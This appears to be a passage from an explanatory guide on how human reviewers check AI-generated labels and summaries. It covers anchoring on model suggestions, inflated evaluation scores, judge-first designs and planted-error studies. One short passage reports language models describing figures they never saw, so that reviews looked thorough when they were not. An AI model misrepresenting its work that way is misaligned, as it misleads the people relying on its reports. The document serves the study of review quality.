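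Better models may not solve the problem if people use them to submit more. In Naito's example, the number of applications triples while the error rate halves, so harmful approvals rise by half. Hiring helps only temporarily, since doubling the number of reviewers delays the overload by 2.6 years if the work grows by 30% a year.

Naito collected no empirical data, calls the inequality an "uncalibrated hypothesis", and ran simulations on assumed growth rates. He does mention a real court filing that cited nonexistent cases. Neither the lawyer nor the trial court caught them, and the trial court's order relied on them until an appeal court overturned it. This shows that two layers of review can fail together, but not that overload was the cause.

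Naito's sources also suggest that institutions can respond in other ways. A study of more than 200,000 applications to the European Patent Office found that examination took longer when the office was busier, so at least part of the extra load resulted in delay. The preprint server arXiv responded to a surge of submissions by limiting each author to two a month. Institutions seem most likely to approve work without examining it when they can neither refuse nor delay it.

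Most annotation projects have more control over their workload than a patent office does. Naito restricts his argument to institutions that anyone can submit to, whereas a research group decides how many summaries its model writes. The group can still overload its reviewers, since generating another 10,000 summaries costs little and the delivery date may be fixed. But it can adopt the most useful part of Naito's proposal by limiting the reviewers' total hours and letting unfinished work wait. If 1,000 summaries need four minutes each and the group has 40 hours, its reviewers can check 600 properly. The other 400 should stay out of the dataset or carry a provenance record with no reviewer's name. This is better than spending an average of 2.4 minutes on each of the 1,000 and marking them all as reviewed.

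## What happens when reviewers see a model's suggestion first

A team short on reviewer time might try to save some by showing reviewers the model's answer and asking them to correct it where necessary. The reviewer of the drug trial could work in three ways. She could read the report without help and write down how many patients finished. She could start from the model's answer, 240, and decide whether to accept it. Or she could write down her own answer, then look at the model's and decide whether to change hers.

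The order affects what she looks for. Without help, she has to find the completion figure herself and will probably arrive at 212. If she sees the model's 240 first, she may search the report for that number, find it and move on. If she sees it after writing 212, the mismatch gives her a reason to look again. Psychologists call the pull of the first answer "anchoring". Automation bias, the tendency to scrutinize a machine's output less than the evidence warrants, has much the same effect when the first answer comes from a model.

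### Labels that move towards the model's

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how a model's suggestions affect people's labels when there is no single right answer. They collected over 7,000 annotations from 410 crowdworkers. Most of the experiment used 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about health and vaccine decisions during the pandemic. Annotators could give each quote any of 20 labels, such as "Not wanting to get the virus", or none. Five people labelled each quote in each version of the task, and nobody did more than one version.

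One version of the task had no suggestions. In the others, annotators saw GPT-4's labels as text below the quote, as the same text marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted in the form. The table shows the share of GPT-4's labels that annotators also chose.

| Annotators who had to choose the label | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
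| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

At the usual threshold of three out of five, the overlap with GPT-4 roughly doubled. Marking the suggestions as AI-generated made little difference, although crowdworkers in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues had viewed texts less favorably when they were marked this way. Highlighting the labels in advance increased unanimity the most, from 8% to 38%.

Annotators took longer with suggestions than without them. They spent an average of 54.3 seconds per item without suggestions, 78 with plain text suggestions, 78.8 with suggestions marked as AI and 66.2 with highlighted labels. But annotators who saw suggestions also had to answer a question about how helpful the suggestions were, so the experiment doesn't show that suggestions slow people down. Highlighted labels saved time only if that question took more than about 12 seconds.

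Annotators who saw suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task better. They failed the built-in comprehension checks about as often as annotators who saw none, so their confidence is not good evidence of better labels.

The shift could also change the conclusions of a study that used the labels. The majority gave the label "Basing decisions on data" to only four quotes without suggestions, but to 19 with text suggestions. The higher count would make data look like a common reason for vaccine decisions in these communities.

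The assisted labels were not necessarily worse. Unaided annotators agreed with each other only weakly to moderately, and a suggestion may have reminded some people of a fitting label they had overlooked in a list of 20. The annotators were crowdworkers, and Schroeder and colleagues note that specialists might resist suggestions better. But the shift is a problem if the team wants to use the labels to grade the model that suggested them, even if some of the new labels are better.

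### Grading a model with labels it suggested

Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 by the overlap (F1) between its labels and the reference labels. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from people who had seen no suggestions and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1, an open model, went from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. Each model's labels were identical in both comparisons, so the scores rose only because the reference labels changed.

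A simple case shows how this happens. Suppose a model labels 100 articles and unaided reviewers would agree with 70 of its labels. The team shows reviewers the labels, and they accept half of the 30 that they would otherwise have changed. The new reference agrees with the model on 85 articles, so its measured accuracy rises from 70% to 85%. If *a* is the share of labels on which unaided reviewers agree with the model, and *k* is the share of the remaining labels that they accept because they saw them, the measured score is

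$$a + (1-a)\,k$$

The suggestions also distort comparisons between models. A rival model that agreed with the unaided reviewers on all 100 articles would score 85%, because the reference now differs from it on 15. The two models would therefore appear equally good.

Some of the higher score may be deserved, since the unaided reviewers could have been wrong about some of those 15 articles. To find out, someone has to use the evidence to decide the correct label for each article whose label changed, without knowing which label came from the model.

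Adding more reviewers doesn't help much if they all see the same suggestion. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites Fort and Sagot's finding that errors in human-only annotation tend to be random, whereas errors in labels that started as machine suggestions are more systematic. A majority vote removes many random errors but keeps an error that most reviewers copied from the same suggestion.

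Taking suggestions from a different model may not solve the problem either. GPT-4's and Llama's labels matched each other better (0.62) than either model's labels matched those of the unaided annotators. Labels that people adopted from Llama would therefore probably favour GPT-4 as well.

### What wrong suggestions do to experts

Wrong suggestions are easier to study in medical imaging because the cases have reference diagnoses. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast findings. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a category for each one. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The group sizes below come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023),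 a press release from RSNA, the society that published the study.

| Experience | Readers | Correct ratings, suggestion right | Correct ratings, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The table doesn't show how much harm the suggestions did, because nobody read the mammograms without a suggestion. For example, if the inexperienced readers would have got 60% right on their own, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40.

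In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) adds that the experiment's suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The experiment shows that suggestions can mislead radiologists at every level, but its percentages do not estimate what happens in a hospital.

A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include unaided readings. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI findings. On the scans where the AI reported an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called 63% unremarkable without its help and only 23% with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 60% to 47%, and very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Each percentage is based on only 30 ratings, so the very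 experienced readers may still have been affected somewhat.

Wrong suggestions can make people less accurate even when suggestions help on average. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* compared people's readings of X-rays before and after AI feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, the feedback would help on average as long as the AI was right in more than about 26% of cases. For students, who lost 9.6 points to wrong feedback, the threshold would be about 42%. Most useful models would pass both thresholds, but a team that hired reviewers to find the model's mistakes needs them to be accurate when the model is wrong, which is when the feedback lowered accuracy.

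A model can also mislead people by failing to mark something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. An annotation tool that highlights doubtful claims might have the same effect. If it highlights the sentence about prescriptions in the trial summary but not the one containing "240 patients", the reviewer may assume that the second sentence has already been checked.

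Sánchez also cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert, so the problem doesn't seem specific to machines. Training doesn't seem to remove it either. In a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, those who received wrong suggestions from a language model in three of six cases reasoned less accurately. All the participants had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

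### Making corrections cheap

Some reviewers may accept a wrong suggestion because correcting it takes more work. Beck and colleagues tested this with 2,784 crowdworkers, who checked carbon dioxide figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. Some only had to flag a wrong figure, while others also had to enter the right one. Those who had to enter corrections flagged fewer figures and accepted more wrong ones. A performance bonus had no consistent effect.

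A team could let reviewers flag an error with one click and have someone else fix it. The team would need more people for the repairs, but flagging an error would no longer create extra work for the reviewer.

Attitudes toward AI and automation mattered more than age or other demographic traits. Beck and colleagues surveyed people about these attitudes before inviting them to the annotation task. Participants who were sceptical of AI found errors more reliably and were more accurate overall, while those who favoured automation relied on the suggestions too much. The researchers didn't assign these attitudes at random, so sceptics may also have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they usually work. Making a trusting reviewer more sceptical therefore might not improve her work as much.

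### Experts who rated before seeing the AI's score

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) showed experts the model's scores only after the experts had given their own. EduPanel is an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on aspects such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first rated 12 videos on ten aspects without help. They then saw the system's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each score, and could change their own ratings. The researchers had altered some of the system's scores by at least two points, which left 26 usable planted errors. They told the experts that the assistant could be wrong, but not that they had planted errors.

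The experts clearly disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores. In signal detection theory, these rates give a sensitivity (*d*′) of about 1.1, slightly below that of the invented reviewer who caught 50% of errors with the same false-alarm rate. The experts caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. They also caught more of the scores that were too generous (51%) than of those that were too harsh (40%).

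The experts changed only 21% of their own ratings where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often notice a bad score without changing their own. That can be the right response, since an expert who gave a video 4 and then sees a wrong score of 2 should usually keep her 4.

The experts failed to reject most of the planted errors, but more importantly, the errors worsened only about 11 of the 312 ratings on those items. Those 11 were 17% of the revised ratings, and they moved away from the reference and towards the wrong score. Rating the items before seeing the AI's scores probably protected the experts, but the size of this effect is unknown because no group saw the scores from the start.

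The experts' reluctance to revise also limits what they gain from good suggestions. On the unaltered scores, their average distance from the reference fell only from 0.87 to 0.73 points. Some of that gain may not be real, because the researcher who set the reference had read the AI's comments. When Dong and colleagues used references based only on the experts' unaided ratings, the gain shrank to between 0.05 and 0.10. Some of the improvement could also come from practice, because the study had no group that rated the videos twice without seeing the AI.

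The experts agreed with each other more after seeing the AI's scores, and Dong and colleagues count this as separate evidence that the system helps. But the crowdworkers who saw GPT-4's suggestions also agreed more, and seeing the same score can make people agree even when the score is wrong.

### When a model's criticism helps

EduPanel also found a mistake that the experts had missed. A video on cell division placed DNA copying in the wrong phase, and all 12 experts had accepted the explanation. One expert said they lacked the knowledge to judge it. Dong and colleagues found up to 16 cases in which the system seemed to have caught something the experts overlooked, though some may be ordinary disagreements.

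Unlike a suggested label, a criticism like this gives the reviewer something specific to check. She can look up when cells copy their DNA, whereas a bare "2 out of 5" leaves her to find the reason herself. In 2024 OpenAI tried this approach with CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise ChatGPT's code for human reviewers. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. Both the models and the code they criticise have improved a great deal since then.

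More recent evidence shows that models can write good criticisms of difficult material. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists spent 469 hours judging whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by the evidence. On a score that combined all three, GPT-5.2 reached 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper.

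GPT-5.2 probably had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers limited each AI reviewer to five criticisms per paper. Human reviewers made 8.8 on average, including minor ones that lowered their score. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated human. But about a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms had no close match in any human review, so an editor who read both would learn of problems people had missed.

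A second AI reviewer would add less than a second person, because pairs of AI reviewers overlapped on 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of people. The AI reviewers also shared some weaknesses, such as losing track of details across long papers, not knowing a subfield's conventions and exaggerating minor problems. The study supports giving reviewers AI criticisms but doesn't prove that doing so works, because Kim and colleagues measured how good the criticisms were, not whether people who read them find more errors.

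The strongest evidence that assistance improves people's work comes from medicine. Sánchez reports a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women in which AI-supported screening found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. In a colonoscopy trial, doctors using software that pointed out suspicious growths found at least one in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% without the software.

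Language models have a weaker record of helping doctors with open-ended diagnosis. In a trial with 50 physicians, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on complex cases, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that assistance works best when the software points to a specific place that a doctor can quickly inspect. A full diagnosis is harder to use because checking it takes much the same reasoning as making one. None of the trials tested this explanation, but if it also applies to text, a criticism with a quoted passage would help reviewers more than a finished verdict.

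Assistance can save time and still lead to errors. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, AI support cut the average reading time from 21 to 13 seconds per examination. Readers' sensitivity fell by 7% and their specificity rose by 28%, which could mean they had become less willing to flag anything. That may be a good trade for a screening programme with too many false alarms, but it would be a bad one for a team trying to keep wrong reference labels out of a test set.

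### Judging first, and what it costs

Making a judgment before seeing the model's suggestion reduces anchoring, but it also makes people less willing to take good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 kinds of finding in X-rays of 40 dogs. One group saw the AI's results with the image, and the other saw them only after making a provisional diagnosis. The second group agreed with the AI less often, whether the AI was right or wrong, and rarely changed a diagnosis after seeing its results. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

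The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but the group that saw its suggestions first benefited only slightly because they also accepted its mistakes. They showed little anchoring on critical or life-threatening findings, perhaps because they checked those more carefully regardless of the AI's suggestions.

Both groups took about the same time, which surprised the researchers. But *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) cites work in which people decided faster and felt more confident when they saw the AI's recommendation first, but relied less on wrong recommendations when they judged first. It also cites a study that found no difference in accuracy between the two orders.

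*WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes how the language-learning company Duolingo used a judge-first design to build a dataset. Its labels record what short texts in 11 languages reveal about the speaker, for instance that the speaker is a parent or a vegetarian. The researchers began with about 195,000 texts that already had unreliable labels. A model labelled part of the collection, and the researchers selected around 3,000 texts, favouring those where the model disagreed with the old labels. One trained annotator per language relabelled them without seeing the model's answers. A senior expert then reviewed a selection of the remaining disagreements and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

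This order let the researchers use the model to find overlooked cases without showing its answer to the annotator. For example, the original annotators had missed the vegetarian label on an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which the model had labelled correctly under the project's rules. A model still had some influence on the annotators, because experts had written those rules with help from GPT-4o's summaries of earlier examples.

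The main drawback is that a person has to label every item from scratch. Unaided annotators needed 54 seconds per item for the New York quotes, and at that rate 1,000 items take 15 hours. If the model disagrees on 300 of them and each second look takes a minute, the total is 20 hours. Duolingo limited the work by relabelling only a small part of its collection and using one annotator per language, so Gao and colleagues could not measure agreement between annotators. They also didn't compare their design with one in which annotators see suggestions first, so we can't tell from the dataset how much anchoring it prevented.

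Judging first is harder with longer texts, because a reviewer can't write her own summary of every trial before reading the model's. Instead, she can fill in a list of required details from the trial report before she opens the summary. If the report gives 212 patients and the summary says 240, she will already have the report's number written down.

The team should save both a reviewer's first answer and her final one. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AI systems, uses this arrangement, known as the judge-advisor system, to measure how much people rely on advice. If the team stores only final answers, it can't tell whether a reviewer agreed with the model from the start or switched to its answer. With both, it can count how often she changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the model's suggestion, and how often she did the reverse.

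If reviewers can't judge every item before seeing the model's suggestion, they can do so for a random sample. Suppose they label 200 of 1,000 items without help and the other 800 with suggestions in view. If the model's labels match 70% of the unaided labels and 85% of the assisted ones, the suggestions have raised agreement by about 15 percentage points, give or take 7. The team can then grade the model on only the 200 unaided items and use the other 800 for purposes where inflated agreement does less harm.

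## How reviewers find errors they were not told to look for

If a reviewer writes down her own answer first, the model's suggestion is less likely to sway her, but she still looks for the same errors. If her instruction sheet tells her to compare every patient number in a summary with the trial report, she will probably catch a wrong number, but she may miss a sentence that names the wrong drug. Catching the wrong drug would be unprompted detection, which a team relies on for every kind of error that nobody thought to put on the sheet.

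### How a task narrows attention

People often miss something in plain view when they are busy with another task, an effect psychologists call inattentional blindness. In an experiment by Simons and Chabris (1999), viewers counted basketball passes in a film, and about half missed a person in a gorilla suit who walked into the middle of the scene. Hardly anyone misses the gorilla when watching without counting.

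In *The invisible gorilla strikes again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of scans for lung nodules, small growths that can be cancerous. One set also contained an inserted picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of a typical nodule. Only four radiologists reported it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of the other 20 had looked directly at it. A log showing that a reviewer scrolled past a sentence is therefore poor evidence that she took it in.

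Expertise may help a little. According to *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, none of the novices in that experiment noticed the gorilla, and skilled basketball players notice the gorilla in the film more often than beginners do. But according to the paper's subtitle, expertise can also increase inattentional blindness. Radiologists also miss things that matter to the patient. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review, found five papers on radiology, some of which used unexpected findings of this kind, such as a large breast mass.

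### A gorilla in a dataset

Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, ran a similar test with data analysis. They gave students an invented dataset with the body mass index and daily step count of 1,786 people. Anyone who plotted one against the other saw a picture of a waving gorilla. One group of students had to test three hypotheses, for example that men and women differed in their average number of steps, and then say whether they could conclude anything else. The other group only had to say what they concluded from the data. Testing the hypotheses didn't require a plot, so the first group could finish without seeing the gorilla.

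Yanai and Lercher reported that students without a hypothesis were almost five times more likely to find the gorilla. That figure is an odds ratio, which makes the difference sound larger than it was. According to Bayesian Spectacles' *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX*, a reanalysis by Wagenmakers and Gronau, 9 of the 14 students without a hypothesis found it (64%), compared with 5 of the 19 students with one (26%), so students without a hypothesis found it about 2.4 times as often.

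Wagenmakers and Gronau also calculated that these results are about six times more likely if hypotheses distract people than if they make no difference. Someone who thought both equally likely beforehand should now be about 86% sure that hypotheses distract people. The ratio drops to three if hypotheses might also help. The comparison leaves out 11 students who never started or soon gave up. Students with hypotheses seemed more likely to drop out in this way, though that could be chance.

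In *The data-hypothesis relationship*, Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021) object that the experiment works like a magician's trick, because the researchers hide something, distract people and then reveal what they missed. They think the gorilla is irrelevant to health data, much as a gorilla-shaped cloud is to a meteorologist, and argue that nobody can look at data without some expectation of what might be interesting.

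Yanai and Lercher (2021), in *The data-hypothesis conversation*, reply that their test was meant to find out whether hypotheses distract people. They used the gorilla only to tell which students had plotted the data. That seems a good answer to the first two objections. But the students with hypotheses also had more work to do before the open question, which could explain part of the difference.

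Yanai and Lercher accept that everyone brings background knowledge but say that calling it a hypothesis uses the word too broadly. Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021), in *Data bias*, insist that data mean nothing until an observer brings a question to them. Whichever word is used, Felin and colleagues' point applies to reviewers. A reviewer without a checklist still looks for what her training has taught her to expect. Radiologists, for example, rarely find an unexpected disease by chance. According to *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, they train to detect such findings and may have specific search strategies for them.

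Felin and colleagues also suggest that people would presumably find the gorilla if asked to "look for something unusual". That instruction would be easy to add, but the experiment gives some reason to doubt that it would work. Yanai and Lercher asked the students with hypotheses whether they could conclude anything else, and 14 of the 19 still missed the gorilla.

### Out-of-place sentences in written reports

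Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021), in *Don't blink*, tested inattentional blindness with text. They gave 90 physicians 12 minutes to read four radiology reports, describe any abnormalities and suggest what to do next. One report had an out-of-place sentence in the middle of its description of the bones. The sentence was a normal eye examination result for 46 physicians and a line from the television series *Doctor Who* for the other 44.

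Thirty-three of the physicians who got the television line (75%) marked or mentioned it, compared with 10 of those who got the eye examination (22%). People who knew about the insertion found it readily in a pilot test, so both sentences were easy to see. The eye examination is much more like a fluent error because it is well-written medical prose in a medical report. Senior physicians flagged the odd sentences more often than residents (61% versus 43%), but that difference could be due to chance.

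Some physicians may have noticed the eye examination and ignored it, since their task was to find signs of disease and normal pupils aren't one. The form had no place for comments on an odd sentence, so the others had to decide what to do with it. Most underlined, circled or copied it. One drew a smiley face beside it, and only one mentioned contacting the radiology department. A reviewer could similarly notice an error without the team ever hearing about it.

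These experiments suggest that even an expert reviewer who concentrates on one kind of error can overlook another, including in text. The percentages don't transfer, because the experiments used a gorilla rather than an error and the physicians weren't checking the reports for mistakes. A gorilla is easier to recognise than most errors, because anyone who notices it knows at once that it doesn't belong. A reviewer can read "The trial followed 240 patients to completion" closely and see nothing wrong until she opens the trial report.

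### Eight planted defects in a plan and a notebook

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) tested unprompted error detection on longer and more realistic material. The participants were 20 professionals at a large technology company, five each from data science, software engineering, product management and design. Each person reviewed a plan and a notebook (a file that combines code, its output and explanatory text) without AI help, and had 30 minutes for both. Participants were told that an AI agent had written the documents.

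The plan and the notebook were for an analysis of how employees used Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and whether heavier users spent more or less time on meetings and email. Participants edited the plan to improve it, then read the notebook and wrote a critique of it as the agent's next prompt. In the instructions, the researchers asked only "Is this a good plan?" and "Is this a good output?" and did not mention that they had planted eight defects, five in both documents and three only in the notebook. The table shows how many of the 20 participants raised each defect.

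| Planted defect | In either document | In the plan | In the notebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees who never used Copilot dropped from the data | 14 | 12 | 5 |
| Only one measure of use, although others were available | 12 | 9 | 8 |
| Employees grouped by organisation but not by seniority | 12 | 10 | 9 |
| Correlation above 0.3 treated as a conclusion | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Bar chart of correlations as the main chart for managers | 8 | 4 | 4 |
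| Chart axis makes near-zero correlations look very different | 3 | not there | 3 |
| Code doesn't do what the text beside it claims | 0 | not there | 0 |
| Write-up never says that the correlations are near zero | 0 | not there | 0 |

The first five defects are stated in the text. For example, the plan is to remove everyone with no Copilot use, and a careful reader can see that this leaves the analysis without a comparison group. The other three appear only when someone checks a claim against its evidence. To catch the last one, a participant had to see that the correlations in the output were about −0.005 and notice that the interpretation covered only what a high or negative correlation would have meant.

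Participants caught the stated defects 51 times out of a possible 100 (five defects times 20 people), but the others only 3 times out of a possible 60. This comparison is a little unfair, because they had two chances to catch the stated defects, first in the plan and then in the notebook. In the notebook alone, they caught the stated defects 28% of the time and the others 5% of the time. The 28% may be too low, since some participants probably didn't repeat a criticism they had already made of the plan.

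The difference is still large, but the number of defects is small. Some participants may have noticed that the code selected three columns it never used but thought this too trivial to mention. The missing result is harder to explain that way. A manager wanted to know whether Copilot use was correlated with meetings and email. It wasn't, but the write-up never said so, and no participant pointed out the omission. With 20 participants, the true catch rate for that defect could still be as high as about 17%.

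The participants had no checklist, so a narrow instruction can't explain what they missed. They seem to have considered whether the notebook's approach was sensible without checking its sentences against its numbers. An open question may therefore be a poor way to get claims checked, even if it is a good way to get comments on the approach. Ma and colleagues didn't report how many of the participants' other criticisms were wrong, so the experiment gives no false-alarm rate.

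### Whether experts noticed more

Ma and colleagues didn't break these catches down by expertise, but another task in the session gives a hint about its role. Before the reviews, participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, using a coding agent. As the brief pointed out, the dataset had no column showing who had left, so participants had to construct one from other information. Without guidance, the agent built this column from the same variables it then used to predict it, an error data scientists call label leakage. The resulting model was over 90% accurate but provided no information about real employees.

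Fifteen participants produced a model, and 11 of the models had this flaw. None of the 11 participants responsible noticed it, including four whom the researchers classed as experts based on a data science questionnaire. Only two of the 20 participants recognised the problem or deliberately avoided it, and both were experts. This is weak evidence that knowledge helps, because if expertise made no difference, both would still have come from the eight experts about 15% of the time.

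Careful reading didn't make up for missing knowledge. One designer kept reading the agent's output while saying, "I don't understand it and cannot really pick out issues". Another read most of it aloud. The researchers rated both designers' notebooks at only 38% for validity, which covers things like how the missing column was handled and whether the model was sound. Two other participants asked the agent to check its own work. They handed in complete notebooks but missed the leakage.

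Close checking also left less time to finish. The four participants who gave the agent critical guidance, all experts, completed an average of 16% of the required output, while those who reviewed its work superficially completed 79%. The two groups' validity scores were closer, at 62% and 52%. Both groups were tiny, and job candidates originally had several days for this task, so the experts might also have finished with more time. Reviewers whose employers count finished items per hour must likewise choose between checking closely and finishing more.

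People who trusted AI more before the session felt more confident in their notebooks afterwards, but their notebooks weren't better. A machine check could also miss the leakage. The researchers had a language model propose 160 scores for the notebooks and then corrected 15 of them, mostly because the model had misjudged leakage or related flaws. Since they saw the proposed scores first, they may have accepted some other wrong ones.

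### Errors planted in journal manuscripts

Medical journals have run larger experiments of this kind on peer reviewers, who also read a finished text with little instruction about what errors to look for. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that the *BMJ* had accepted, added eight weaknesses in its design, analysis or interpretation, and sent it to 420 reviewers. Those who returned a report commented on an average of two of the eight. Hiding the authors' names or asking reviewers to sign their reports made no clear difference.

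Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) ran a similar test and added training. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, 607 *BMJ* reviewers received three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. Some reviewers attended a workshop or worked through a training package between papers, but the training had only a slight effect. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

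These counts cover only what the reviewers wrote down. Someone who has found a fatal flaw may recommend rejection without listing the other errors. But this can't fully explain the unreported errors, because reviewers who didn't recommend rejection reported fewer errors than those who did. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper mentioned its unfair allocation of patients to treatments, compared with under 40% of those who didn't reject it. Unfair allocation can invalidate a trial, so most reviewers who noticed it would presumably have mentioned it.

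The *BMJ* reviewers caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, and the professionals in the experiment by Ma and colleagues caught about a third (54 of 160). The similarity is probably a coincidence, since the errors and tasks were so different. But both results suggest that a qualified person asked for an open review is likely to miss more planted errors than she finds.

### Telling reviewers what to compare

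A team that can't list every error in advance can still list the comparisons a reviewer should make. For a trial summary, she could compare each claim with the report, each number in the text with the corresponding table, and the conclusion with the main result. She might then find the wrong drug even though nobody told her to check the drug. The three notebook defects that people can find only by checking a claim against its evidence are similar mismatches, between text and output, text and code, or a chart and its numbers. Ma and colleagues didn't test whether telling people to make these comparisons would help them find the defects.

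In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, two older language models reviewed 55 conference manuscripts with 145 planted errors. They detected 12.1% of the errors when given an ordinary request for a review. They detected 22.2% with a second prompt that listed specific checks: comparing the numbers in the abstract with the results and tables, comparing claims about figures with the figures themselves, and checking that references to figures and tables matched their content.

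The second prompt asked for comparisons that covered two of the three broad categories of planted error, so detection was not purely unprompted. Its results aren't broken down by category, so they don't show whether the models also found more errors that the prompt hadn't pointed to, such as a reversed conclusion. The models received this prompt only with manuscripts that contained errors, so it is also unclear how many false alarms came with the gain, and a model that simply reported errors more often would also have scored better.

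The same experiment also showed that a review can look thorough when it isn't. About half of the reviews written without access to the figures described them anyway. With text alone and the ordinary prompt, one model detected 36% of the altered numbers and the other 1%. Both models are well behind current ones, so these rates are weak evidence of what a new model would catch.

Older research on software inspection compared how well people found faults under different instructions. Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), in *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections*, had 48 computer science students look for faults in specifications, documents that describe what a program should do. Some used no particular method, some used a checklist of faults, and some followed a procedure designed to uncover one class of fault. The students with a checklist found no more faults than those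 without a method. The students with a procedure found more of the faults it targeted and were no worse at finding others.

That last result suggests that following a specific procedure need not stop people from noticing other problems. It conflicts somewhat with the gorilla experiments, possibly because the procedures made students work through the document, whereas the hypotheses let students skip plotting the data. Some later replications found no advantage for the procedures, so their benefit is also uncertain.

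Telling reviewers of machine-written text which comparisons to make seems better supported than letting them decide what to check. People given an open question caught few mismatches between a claim and its evidence, and models caught more errors when a prompt named the comparisons. The evidence that a list makes reviewers miss other errors is weaker, and most of it comes from tasks unlike reviewing. Still, a reviewer who stops at the end of the list will miss whatever isn't on it, so the team also needs a way to invite other findings.

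### Asking for other problems

The simplest way to catch unlisted errors is to add an "other problem" field at the end of the form. It gives reviewers somewhere to report an odd sentence, which the physicians in *Don't blink* didn't have. But a question that comes after a list may get little thought. The students with hypotheses had such a question, and most of them still missed the gorilla. Reviewers can get used to typing "none" if the field is compulsory, and they have a reason to leave it empty if it requires a long explanation. One click to mark the sentence should be enough, with any comment optional.

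A team could also put the open question first. The reviewer would read the summary and the report once and note anything that seems wrong before seeing the checklist, which would show her that the team cares mainly about patient numbers. No published experiment seems to have tested this order on machine-written text, and Ma and colleagues' results suggest that the open reading alone would miss most mismatches with the evidence. If the open reading adds two minutes to a four-minute check, 1,000 summaries take 100 hours instead of about 67.

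The test is also easy to run. The team could plant a few kinds of error that its checklist doesn't name, randomly assign half of the reviewers to start with the open question and half to start with the checklist, and compare how many of the planted errors each group catches. The test should also include unaltered summaries, because reviewers asked to look for anything odd will probably flag more correct text.

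### Giving reviewers different roles

A team can give each of three reviewers a different job instead of asking them all to do the same review. Software inspectors developed this approach, which they call perspective-based reading. One person reads a specification as its future user, one as the programmer and one as the tester. The tester, for instance, tries to write a test for each requirement and gets stuck if a requirement is ambiguous.

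For trial summaries, one reviewer could check every claim against the trial report, a second could read as a patient deciding whether to take the drug, and a third could check whether the conclusion follows from the results. If the summary leaves out the three people who went to hospital, there is no claim about them to check, but the reviewer reading as a patient has a reason to ask about serious harms. Assigning roles may therefore be especially helpful for finding omissions.

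People from different professions already divide the work this way to some extent. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, designers questioned the purpose of the analysis and commented on the charts, product managers asked who would read the result, and data scientists and engineers examined the method first. A team that recruits only data scientists may therefore get excellent criticism of the method but little feedback on whether the summary answers the reader's question.

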